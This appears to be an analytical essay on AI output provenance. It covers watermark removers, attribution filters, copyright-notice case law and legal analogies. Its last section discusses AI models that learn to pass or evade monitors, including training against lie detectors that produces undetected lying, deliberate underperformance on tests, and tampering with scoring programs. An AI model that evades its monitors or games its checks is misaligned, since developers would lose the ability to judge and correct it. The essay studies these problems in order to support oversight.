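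The guidelines apply Article 50 to complete AI systems under open licences but exclude separate components, which leaves room for dispute over open-source removers. A developer who publishes code that sends text to a language model of the user's choice might argue that the code is only a component. An authority could reply that the code and the model together form a system for rewriting text. Even if the authority won, it would still have to enforce the decision against a developer who may be unpaid and outside the EU.

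The Code's ban on circumvention tools binds only signatories, and a developer of watermark removers has little reason to sign. California's Act doesn't forbid removal tools. US copyright law bans some tools for getting around technical protections that control access to copyrighted works or how people use them, but a watermark that only identifies AI content usually does neither.

### Removed copyright notices in US law

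Section 1202 of the US Copyright Act protects copyright management information, which includes a work's title, its author's name, its owner and the terms for using it. This information can appear in a printed notice or in a photograph's metadata. It is illegal to "intentionally remove or alter any copyright management information" without permission from the owner or the law, if the section's other conditions are met. A court can award $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation.

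The other conditions make such cases difficult to win. The person must know, or in a civil case have reasonable grounds to know, that the removal will "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal an infringement" of copyright. In *Stevens v. CoreLogic* (2018), photographers complained that software for property listings had stripped metadata from their pictures. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the mere possibility of infringement wasn't enough, and ruled against them because they hadn't shown that the company knew or should have known that the removal would lead to it.

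Section 1202 of US copyright law gives little protection to a mark that identifies an image as AI-generated. Copyright requires a human author, so a picture made entirely by AI has no copyright to infringe. Removing its mark could be unlawful if the picture copied someone's protected work and the mark helped identify that work, but a typical AI watermark doesn't contain that information.

Courts also disagree about whether section 1202 applies only when the copy is otherwise identical to the original. A federal court in Texas rejected that requirement in 2023. In California, programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI because Copilot could reproduce their code without its licence notices. A federal judge dismissed their section 1202 claims in 2024, since they hadn't shown identical copies. The Ninth Circuit agreed later that year to consider the question.

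Supporters of requiring an identical copy argue that someone who writes a similar work without a notice hasn't removed anything from the original. Opponents reply that the statute doesn't mention identical copies, and that a copier could avoid liability by making trivial changes. Suppose Copilot's filter, which Ippolito and colleagues studied, changes a variable name but leaves the rest of a copied function intact. The requirement could defeat a claim over the missing notice, although the programmer who wrote the original function could still sue for ordinary copyright infringement.

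A claimant can instead challenge the removal of notices before training, when the developer still has exact copies. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors alleged that Meta had stripped copyright notices from books it used to train its Llama language models. In March 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria allowed the claim to proceed because Meta might have removed the notices to stop Llama from reproducing them and revealing its training data. In June he ruled for Meta on the claim because he had already found, on the evidence before him, that the training was fair use, so the removal could not have concealed any infringement.

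Under this ruling, the claim depends on whether the training was fair use. A developer could remove notices to hide which books it used and still not be liable under section 1202 if its use of the books was lawful. If a court found that the training infringed copyright, removing the notices could be a second violation, provided the authors could prove that the developer had the required knowledge.

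Judges in New York have also disagreed about who can bring such a claim. In 2024, one dismissed the news site Raw Story's case against OpenAI because the site hadn't shown a concrete injury from the removal of information in training data. Another allowed The Intercept, also a news site, to pursue a similar claim. The disagreement is partly about whether removal harms a publisher when nobody has yet seen a copy of its article without the author's name.

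### Laws on marks and the sources of training data

The marking rules mostly address whether AI made something, and often which system made it. They don't require the mark to name the works an output depends on. Under the Commission's guidelines, providers needn't keep a full provenance chain. China's implicit labels identify the provider, and California's hidden disclosure identifies the provider and the system, but neither names an artist or author from the training data.

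An image service might use attribution-threshold filtering so that nobody can trace its pictures to any one artist. The service can still satisfy Article 50(2) if every picture has a working watermark and a valid credential. The Code's ban on circumvention tools doesn't apply, because the filter doesn't alter the marks. Section 1202 probably doesn't apply either, unless the provider also removed copyright information from the works.

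Other rules require some openness about training data. The EU requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training, and California has a similar law for generative AI. A photographer might learn from such a summary that a provider used a collection containing her pictures, but she couldn't tell from it whether a particular output depends on them.

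The COPIED Act would go further by requiring consent before anyone knowingly uses works with provenance information to train AI for commercial purposes. That would help creators control what goes into a model, but it wouldn't require the model's outputs to be traceable to the works they had agreed to share. The EU's AI Office can order a provider to keep data and explain how its system works, but only to check compliance with the AI Act, which doesn't require providers to attribute individual outputs to their training sources.

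## Is making outputs untraceable by design compliance or evasion?

An image service could obey every marking law and still release only pictures that nobody can trace to a particular artist. This would be designed-in deniability, which means building a system so that nobody can trace its outputs to their source, whether or not the source contributed. The missing trace is misleading if the artist's work contributed to the picture, and accurate otherwise. Gifford and his critics disagree mainly about which of these two cases a low counterfactual radius shows.

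### The case for compliance

Gifford thinks companies that deny copying should have to back up the denial. He told MIT that they need to revise their models "so they can show they're not creating derivatives of individual people or items". He considers this an obligation for the industry, not a loophole.

His proposal would shift some of the burden of proof from the artist to the company. An artist who suspects copying usually has to make a case against a company that holds the model, the training data and the records. A company that filtered its pictures by counterfactual radius would have to measure each picture's dependence on every artist before releasing it, and an auditor could repeat the measurement.

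The filter would also change which pictures people receive, because it rejects near copies that depend on one photograph. This leaves the photographer better off than she would be if the same generator had no filter. If a picture passes because it would have been nearly the same without any of her photographs, it is hard to say what it took from her. Similarly, a painter owes Thomas Jones nothing if he would have painted the same landscape without seeing Jones's work.

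Privacy is a separate argument for making outputs untraceable. Dai and Gifford found that generated faces often don't depend on any one person in the training data. Suppose a hospital publishes artificial X-rays for teaching. If each image would be nearly the same without any one patient's scans, it reveals little about her, although her scans could still have affected which images passed the filter.

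People who appear in training data and people who created it can disagree about whether AI outputs should be traceable. A portrait photographer may want to trace every generated picture that draws on her work, while the person she photographed may want those pictures to be untraceable.

### The case for evasion

Dai and Gifford recognise that their finding could also help companies avoid copyright law. A US claimant has to prove access to the work, and they write that unattributability "ostensibly provides a refutation of access". A company could train on copyrighted pictures and sell substitutes, as long as it copied on a large enough scale. It would be easier to hold someone responsible for copying 300 pictures than 300 million. Paul Melcher, who has worked in image licensing for more than 20 years, calls this "a legal shield" in Kaptur. He writes that Gifford's talk of an obligation "deserves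 more argument than it has received".

This defense may be weaker than it looks. A radius of zero shows only that the model could have produced the picture without a particular work. It doesn't rule out access, which means the opportunity to copy the work. To measure the radius, the company also needs a list of the works in each unit and the components that learned from them, and that list is a record that it had the works. If copying them for training was unlawful, filtering the outputs later doesn't make it lawful.

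A more serious objection is that a company could pass the test without serving the purposes people want attribution for, such as paying artists. Suppose 1,000 artists paint in the same style, and a model needs the work of about 900 of them to reproduce it. Leaving out any one artist makes no difference, so each artist's measured contribution is zero, and so is the total, even though the model couldn't produce the style without them. If payments followed the radius, the company would owe none of the 1,000 artists anything. Gifford himself says the finding raises questions about how authors get paid, and Dai told Semafor, in *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026), that "we might have to rethink what intellectual property means".

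Creators also want credit. Creative Commons' *Attribution & AI Outputs* (2026), a brief from the organisation behind a widely used set of free licences, cites research suggesting that creators sometimes value credit more than payment. Credit also leads people to the original work and helps readers check where a claim came from. A low radius gives a provider a reason not to credit any creators.

For now, creators would lose the prospect of attribution-based payment more than a working payment system. Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026), a team at Sony AI, write in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew* that current attribution methods aren't reliable or robust enough for real-world use. If better methods arrive, an attribution-threshold filter would reject the pictures for which paying one artist is easiest to justify, so the artist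 would lose the payment, though the company would lose the picture too.

Creators can make some claims without tracing any output. Melcher recommends arguing that generated images flood the market and drive down licence fees. Two federal judges disagreed about this kind of argument in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup rejected it and compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria called that comparison inapt and wrote that market dilution would often decide such cases. He still ruled for Meta, because the plaintiffs hadn't made the argument or gathered the evidence. That evidence consists of licensing data and price histories, which a filter doesn't affect. Payments could also depend on which works a company used for training, if it kept good records from the start.

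Much therefore depends on what a provider says about a picture that passes the test. The provider can say that leaving out any one artist changes the picture by less than a set threshold, and an auditor can check this. The test doesn't support the much larger claim that the picture doesn't derive from anyone's work. Press coverage has already blurred the difference. According to Gizmodo's *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI*, an output can look exactly like an artist's work and stay the same when that work is removed from the data, but Dai and Gifford make no such general claim.

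### Users who object to watermarks

A provider that filters its outputs controls the whole system, whereas a user who strips a watermark controls only a finished text and may not object to labelling AI content in general.

Meyer, who built the most popular watermark remover, says he is "all for content attribution" but against the watermarking technique. According to Stanciuc, he objects that it "treats authorship as a binary thing", because it marks text whether Claude wrote it or only helped to edit it. Suppose a novelist writes a book in Polish and has Claude translate it. A detector could give the translation the same result as a novel Claude generated from a one-line request.

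Anthropic reports that watermarking didn't affect content, creativity or readability in its internal tests, so the objection is mainly about what readers will infer from a mark. The company warns that a mark doesn't establish authorship, but the United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* points out that a professor or hiring manager who acts on a detector's result may never read that warning. Gizmodo expects many people to assume that Claude created everything in a marked text.

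Anonymous writers have a further reason to object, because a watermark can narrow the search for them even if it is the same for every user and doesn't name them. Suppose an employee has Claude rewrite a complaint so that colleagues won't recognise the style. If only three people in the office use Claude, a positive result leaves three suspects. Limits on who may use the detector reduce this risk, since most employers can't run the check.

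Removing a mark can prevent only one of two kinds of wrong accusation. In the first, a detector correctly finds a mark on an AI-translated essay, but a teacher wrongly concludes that AI wrote it. In the second, a detector flags an essay that no AI has touched. That essay has no mark to remove, and running it through an AI rewriter would add machine-written wording to honest work. Earlier drafts or a document's version history would be a better defence in both cases.

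The legal scholar Lilian Edwards replied to Meyer in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* (2026). She blames wrong inferences more on social norms than on Anthropic, which was open about the mark's limits. Edwards points out that Article 50(2) exempts standard editing but doesn't forbid marking it. She thinks the rule would be nearly useless if providers could mark only entirely AI-generated text, because its purpose is to alert readers that AI may have generated or altered a text. In her view, none of this gives developers "carte blanche" to hack the system, and a writer whose reputation couldn't survive the mark should avoid Claude.

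Edwards is right that disagreeing with a mark doesn't justify removing it. A person who dislikes the technique can campaign against it, choose another service or explain how they used AI, all without depriving readers of information. But Edwards's advice to avoid Claude is harder to follow in the EU, where all providers of text generators must mark their output, than in the United States, where OpenAI doesn't watermark ordinary users' ChatGPT text. She also worries that moderation systems may come to treat a mark, or even a missing one, as evidence of deception. If that happened, the novelist would have a much stronger reason to remove the mark from her text.

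Removing the mark carries its own risks. Edwards concludes that Meyer's tool doesn't breach the AI Act, but that Anthropic could argue the tool violates the company's consumer terms, which prohibit bypassing its "protective measures". She expects consumer authorities and copyright lawyers to treat the use of a remover as "quite a smoking gun". Removing the mark might therefore make an innocent novelist look guiltier.

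### Defeat devices in cars

Emissions law has long distinguished legitimate engineering from designs that only pass a test. In 2015, US regulators accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and turned on full pollution controls only during them.

In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *General Compliance Provisions for Control of Air Pollution* (1999) define a defeat device as a control that makes a car's emission system less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect in normal use. The definition makes exceptions for four kinds of control:

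- those that operate in conditions the official tests substantially include
- those that the vehicle needs for protection against damage or accident
- those that do no more than starting the engine requires
- those that keep an emergency vehicle running at full power during a response.

A control that weakens the system in extreme cold may be lawful if it prevents engine damage, but not if it only saves fuel.

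The US definition doesn't mention the manufacturer's intentions or whether the car passed a test. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1257* (2024), known as Euro 7, is closer to the everyday idea of cheating because it bans designs that make a car appear compliant in a test even though it breaks the rules on the road.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibition of defeat devices* (2000), which covers heavy vehicles, lets the regulator test an engine in any conditions that could reasonably be expected in normal use. If the regulator investigates a design, the manufacturer must show that it contains no defeat device and explain how its software behaves during and outside the official test.

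The clearest AI equivalent of Volkswagen's software would be a filter that a provider switched on only for accounts it knew belonged to auditors. An attribution-threshold filter differs because it runs on every picture. Its weakness is more like that of an official emissions test that includes no motorway driving. A car could pass that test without cheating and still pollute on motorways. Similarly, a picture can pass a test that removes one work at a time and still depend on two copies of the same painting. US regulators can test a car in the missing conditions, and an auditor could remove both copies together.

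The comparison with car emissions fails because pollution is a physical quantity with a legal limit. Two laboratories can measure a car's nitrogen oxides in grams per kilometre and check the results against that limit. No law limits how much a picture may depend on one artist, and the same pictures could be ranked differently by laboratories using different distance measures.

### Splitting cash deposits

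US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. A customer with $27,000 could try to avoid a report by making three deposits of $9,000, which is known as structuring. Each deposit would be lawful by itself, but the U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes it a crime to split the money "for the purpose of evading" the report. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or 10 in aggravated cases.

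Whether a deposit is lawful therefore depends on its purpose. A shopkeeper who deposits $9,000 every evening because she doesn't want to keep cash overnight commits no crime, although her bank records may look like a criminal's. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the US Supreme Court called structuring "not inevitably nefarious" and required prosecutors to prove that a defendant knew it was illegal. Congress removed that requirement later the same year, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*. Prosecutors now have to prove only that the defendant meant to evade the report.

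Purpose could also distinguish providers whose choices look identical from outside. Suppose two companies each leave several copies of a painting in their training data. One never looked for duplicates, while the other kept them because its engineers had noticed that the copies lowered the radius. Investigators could find this difference in internal messages but not in the finished models.

A purpose test works less well for the filter itself, because every provider that installs a filter wants its pictures to fall below a threshold, whether to avoid copying, to avoid evidence of copying, or both.

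The comparison to structuring fails for attribution because structuring evades a legal duty to report, and providers have no legal duty to report which works an output depends on.

Structuring resembles watermark removal more closely. The bank must file the report, but the law also punishes a customer who causes the bank not to file it. Article 50 requires providers to mark outputs but has no matching rule for users who undo the marking. A legislature could add one, and China's ban on malicious removal comes close. But US law doesn't excuse a customer who splits up deposits of honestly earned money only to keep it private. An equally strict rule on watermarks would punish the anonymous employee as well as the fraudster.

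### Clean-room software

Clean-room development relies on the rule that independent creation isn't copying, since no statute specifically covers it. In *NEC v. Intel* (1989), a federal court in California considered chip code written by an engineer who had no access to Intel's code. His version also resembled Intel's, which suggested that the similarities in NEC's disputed code came from what the chip had to do.

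*Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992) shows that a clean-room rewrite doesn't erase liability for earlier copying. An Altai programmer had copied about 30 percent of one of the company's programs from Computer Associates' code. When Altai's management found out, it locked the copied code away and had programmers who hadn't worked on the program rewrite those parts. The courts found that the new version didn't infringe, but Altai still had to pay about $364,000 because the old version did.

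Timing and records therefore distinguish a clean room from an attempt to disguise copying. The company has to keep its engineers away from the original before they write anything, and it needs evidence of who saw what.

Cohen has applied this idea to AI, in a definition based on what a user would produce with a model that never had access to a work. The counterfactual radius also involves a model without the work, but the provider releases the picture from the model that had access to it. With an ensemble, the provider could instead release the version generated with one artist's components switched off. That would be much closer to a clean room, and could suit an artist who wants no part in a particular picture. The provider couldn't do this for every artist at once, because switching off every component would leave no model.

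The comparison also fails if other copies of the work remain in the data. A company can ask an engineer which files she read, but it can't be sure of finding every copy of a painting among a billion images.

### Four criteria and four practices

The three comparisons suggest four criteria for judging a practice that makes outputs harder to trace: whether it changes the underlying conduct or only how visible that conduct is, whether the people responsible disclose it, whether records survive for an auditor, and whether an independent test gives the same result.

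| Practice | Conduct or visibility | Disclosure | Records | Independent test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resemblance filter | Blocks close copies but may let altered ones through | Provider can publish its matching rule | Blocked outputs, if the provider keeps them | Looser measures may find copies that the filter missed |
| Attribution-threshold filter | Reduces dependence on single units, but not on groups or duplicated works | Provider can publish its units, distance measure and threshold | List of units and each picture's radius, if kept | Removing groups of near copies may give a different result |
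| Watermark remover | Changes only visibility | User can tell the reader | Marked original, if the user keeps it | Retrieval from the provider's stored outputs may still find the source |
| Visible-mark switch | Changes only what viewers see at a glance | Provider can announce it | Hidden watermark and metadata remain | Provider's detector still finds the mark |

The option to turn off the visible mark on Gemini's images is the easiest case, because the hidden marks stay in place. It would become evasion if Google also dropped the hidden marks without saying so, or offered the option where the law requires a visible label. In China, an auditor can also check the provider's log of requests for outputs without a visible mark.

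A watermark remover doesn't change how a text was made, so most cases depend on whether the user discloses that. If the novelist tells her publisher that Claude translated the book and keeps the marked original, she hides nothing from the publisher. A student who uses the same program to pass off a chatbot's essay as his own hides what the teacher needs to know. The criteria therefore apply to each use, not to the program alone. Euro 7 similarly counts a modification as tampering only if the vehicle then breaks the rules, and independent workshops can still make and fit replacement parts.

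A resemblance filter is compliance to the extent that it keeps copies, including slightly altered ones, from reaching users. An honest disclosure would describe the filter's rule, such as a limit of 150 matching characters, without claiming that the model doesn't copy.

Disclosure without an independent test has limited value. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* warns of "symbolic compliance", in which companies improve their reputations with watermarks that outsiders can't properly check. In its test of the open-source SynthID-Text, the detector recognised four of five unaltered texts and none of the ten paraphrased or summarised versions. Five prompts are too few to estimate a detection rate, but a company could still have truthfully announced that it watermarked all five texts. The paper proposes audits in which outsiders submit test content without seeing the secret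 key. Companies would also publish hashes of their settings so auditors could detect later changes.

The same arrangement would work for an attribution-threshold filter. A provider could publish a hash of its list of units, its distance measure and its threshold, and show the details only to an auditor. If it later split one artist's work between several units, the list would no longer match the published hash. A provider that accepts such an audit and describes its results accurately can reasonably claim to be complying in Gifford's sense, but one that keeps duplicates to lower the radius is evading, even if every picture passes its own test.

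The auditor would need a different test from the filter's own, such as removing whole groups of near copies. Suppose she tests 1,000 random pictures that the filter released. If 20 change greatly, the filter has passed pictures that depend on duplicated works. If none do, she can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 1,000. A service that releases ten million pictures a day could still release up to 30,000 such pictures daily at that rate, so she should also test prompts that ask for famous works. The group method from Murata and colleagues would be a weaker check, because it often chose the wrong artistic style.

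## How this resembles models that learn to pass their monitors

AI developers use monitors, programs that check a model's outputs or internal activity for unwanted behaviour such as lying. Some also use the monitor's score to train the model, which creates the same problem as filtering outputs against a detector. When someone selects or rewards outputs for a low score, the score can fall either because the unwanted property is gone or because the detector no longer recognises it.

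### Goodhart's law applied to detectors

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when authorities use them for control. The familiar version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reformulated the remark and Marilyn Strathern made it popular.

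Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen. In the regressional variant, the measure is imperfect, so selecting on it also selects for its errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Similarly, the outputs that pass a detector include both those that lack the property and those that have it but were missed. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure.

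The extremal variant occurs when selection leads to cases unlike those the measure was tested on. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, and a detector tested on ordinary essays may be unreliable on heavily rewritten ones.

In the causal variant, someone's intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. A teacher who changes students' grades raises the measure without helping them learn, and a watermark remover lowers a detection score without changing how the text was made. The adversarial variant involves another party with different aims. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them. A student who rewrites an essay until it passes a detector is a modern example.

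The damage from selecting outputs on a measure depends on the measure's errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that pushing a measure too far can be useless or harmful, and that harm is more likely when very large errors are not especially rare. A detector that is slightly wrong about many outputs may therefore be safer to select on than one that is usually right but occasionally misses the property completely.

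### Filtering and training with the same detector

Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 outputs have an unwanted property. A detector flags 90 of them and no other outputs. If the provider withholds those 90, it releases 910 outputs, of which 10 have the property.

Suppose the developer instead trains the model to lower the detector's score. The training removes the property from 50 of the 100 outputs and hides it in the other 50, so the detector flags nothing. The last row of the table shows a more successful case.

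| What the company does | Outputs released | Flagged among them | With the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 90 | 100 |
| Filters once | 910 | 0 | 10 |
| Trains, removing 50 and hiding 50 | 1,000 | 0 | 50 |
| Trains, removing 95 and hiding 5 | 1,000 | 0 | 5 |

Even the less successful training halves the number of outputs with the property. But training also makes the detector useless, since the result is zero whether 50 outputs have the property or five. Training does better than filtering here if it hides the property in ten outputs or fewer, but the company can't use this detector to check whether it has.

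*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on a forum for AI safety researchers, argues that developers should use misalignment detectors to reject models but not to train them. In its example, only 10 percent of training methods produce a trustworthy model, and a test passes 90 percent of trustworthy models and 10 percent of untrustworthy ones. Of 100 models, nine trustworthy and nine untrustworthy ones would pass, so a developer who discards every failure and starts again has a 50 percent chance of ending up with a trustworthy model. If the developer trains models to pass and the test is easy to get around, the chance may stay at 10 percent.

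The post compares this to trying to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Asking strangers to translate a phrase works fairly well to find one, but putting up a poster that announces both the prize and the phrase doesn't, because anyone can look up the answer.

Selection still needs a good test and some trustworthy models to select. By the post's calculation, if only 1 percent of models are trustworthy and they are twice as likely as the others to pass, a model that passes has only a 2 percent chance of being trustworthy.

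A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, points out that training on a test can also make more models trustworthy, so it is sometimes better than using the test only to select models. If training raised the trustworthy share from 10 to 60 percent but also made every model pass, the test could no longer identify the trustworthy ones. The developer would still have a 60 percent chance of getting a trustworthy model, compared with 50 percent from selection.

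The experimental evidence is mixed too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes its models as too weak to manipulate the measure used to train them, but warns that later models might do so. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found that training with a lie detector made models honest in some conditions but led them to lie undetected in others. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that small open models became less harmful or more honest, while newly fitted detectors could still recognise the unwanted property about as well as before. Other versions of the training in the same study led to evasion, so the result shows only that concealment can be avoided.

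### When a filter keeps trying

The advantage of filtering is smaller when a provider generates again after each rejection, as in attribution-threshold filtering. If the property appears by chance in one output in ten, whatever the prompt, the provider releases about 11 affected outputs per 1,000, nearly the same rate as when it filters once.

But suppose the 100 affected outputs come from 100 prompts for which the model always produces the property, such as requests for lyrics it has memorised. If the detector randomly misses one affected output in ten, the provider needs ten attempts per prompt on average to get one that passes. All 100 prompts end up with affected outputs that the detector doesn't flag. Repeated selection has hidden the property completely without changing the model, much as one watermarked text in 44 could fall below a detection threshold.

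A developer who keeps training new models until one passes has the same problem. The reply post notes that the attempts are unlikely to be independent, because they come from the same people, data and ideas. Each failure should therefore lower the developer's confidence in the next model, even if that model passes.

### What is hidden and who is misled

A watermark remover hides how one text was made, and an attribution-threshold filter can hide the sources of a picture. Both concern the history of a finished item. A model trained against a monitor may instead have a hidden tendency that could affect many future outputs in situations the developer never tested.

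These cases also mislead different people. Removing a watermark misleads readers or teachers. A misleading filter affects artists, customers and courts, while the provider that uses it may know what it has done. When a model evades its monitor, the developer may be the first to be misled, because it relies on the monitor to decide whether the model is safe to release.

A developer has a stronger reason to find out whether its model is concealing something than a provider does when its filter protects it from copyright claims. But a clean result also helps the developer meet a release date or reassure a regulator, which weakens that reason.

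### Purpose and responsibility

A company chooses to install a filter, so investigators can apply the purpose test from the previous section by questioning the company's engineers. A model, however, may learn to pass a monitor without anyone intending it. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington research institute, explains that the feedback and reward signals developers use to make a model more helpful can also teach it to pursue the wrong things.

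A model's outputs are often poor evidence of what it intended. *Misalignment classifiers* points out that a wrong answer could be deception or a mistake, and that one model might fail a test of dangerous abilities because it lacks them while another fails deliberately. Some cases are clearer, such as when models tampered with the program scoring their work and could later report that this broke the rules.

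This creates a problem for laws that depend on intention. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, warn that such laws might leave no one liable for harm caused by AI, because current AI programs don't have intentions the way people do. They recommend objective standards, which apply to conduct regardless of what the program intended. They hold that the people who design, deploy and use AI are responsible.

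Courts infer intent from conduct and attribute employees' knowledge and intentions to companies, as the law firm Jones Walker notes in discussing a paper by Gervais and Nay. A court could therefore ask whether a developer knew that training against a monitor can teach a model to hide its behaviour, and what the developer did to check. This resembles the question a court could ask about a company that filters its outputs, even if nobody at the developer wanted the model to hide anything.

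### Checks kept out of selection

Both companies need at least one check that they don't use to choose or train what they release. Suppose such a detector catches 80 percent of outputs with the property, and the same share of those the original detector misses. It would find 8 of the 10 that remain after filtering, and 40 of the 50 that remain after the less successful training. If the company then trained against this detector too, the detector could also become less able to catch them.

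Statisticians have a similar problem when they test many ideas on one reserved set of data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes a way to reuse that set by revealing very little about it, often only a yes. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes revealing only whether an idea passed. For AI outputs, even a pass-or-fail result reveals too much if the company gets one for each output, because it can then keep only the outputs that pass. It would be safer for the people running the reserved check to give one result for a whole release.

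Reusing a test set may do less damage than theory allows. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), a simple strategy can distort results by as much as √(k/n) when someone tests k models on n examples. For 100 models and 10,000 examples, that is 10 percentage points. Popular test sets have shown much less distortion than this, partly because the models tested on them tend to make similar mistakes. This is less reassuring when a company deliberately trains against the test.

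A reserved check also has to fail differently from the check used for selection. When Liang and colleagues altered texts to fool a general classifier, most watermark detectors stopped recognising them too. For images, combining resemblance and attribution checks is more promising. *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?* (2026) treats resemblance and dependence as separate measures, so if duplicates let a copy pass an attribution-threshold filter, a resemblance check could still find it.

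### Unfiltered records

An auditor who sees only the released outputs can't tell how many others the company rejected. Rankings of AI models have the same weakness. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes, let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. In experiments on the site, even submitting identical copies of a model could give a company an advantage.

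*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) cites Meta's testing of 27 versions of its Llama 4 model before a release. If each version independently had a 5 percent chance of beating a rival by luck, at least one would do so 75 percent of the time. Versions of the same model tend to succeed and fail together, which lowers that figure, but outsiders don't know how many versions a company tested or how similar they were. Yang and Chen therefore calculate how many hidden attempts it would take for a published result to lose its statistical support. For a third-place result on another leaderboard, the answer was three versions.

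For a filter, the missing information is the record of rejected outputs and the number of attempts for each prompt. In the earlier example, this record would show that certain requests for lyrics took about ten attempts each while other prompts needed one, so an auditor would know to examine those requests. For a model trained against a monitor, the equivalent is a saved copy from before that training, which the developer can't recover from the trained model.

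### Independent testing

*Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, divides the oversight of AI systems into audits before release, monitoring during use and investigation after something goes wrong. The UK government already tests leading systems before and after release, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. Testing after release matters for filters too, because a provider can change their settings.

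An outside tester who reruns the company's detector will get the same zero. If people can recognise the property, having them look for it directly works better. When 5 percent of outputs have it, as in the less successful training example, a reviewer who reads 60 random outputs has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. At the 1.1 percent rate left by filtering once, the reviewer would need to read about 270 for the same chance.

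Reviewers can check song lyrics by comparing outputs with the originals. But they can't tell from a picture alone whether it depends on one artist's work, and a lie may look like an honest mistake. In those cases, they need access to the model, its training data or the company's records.
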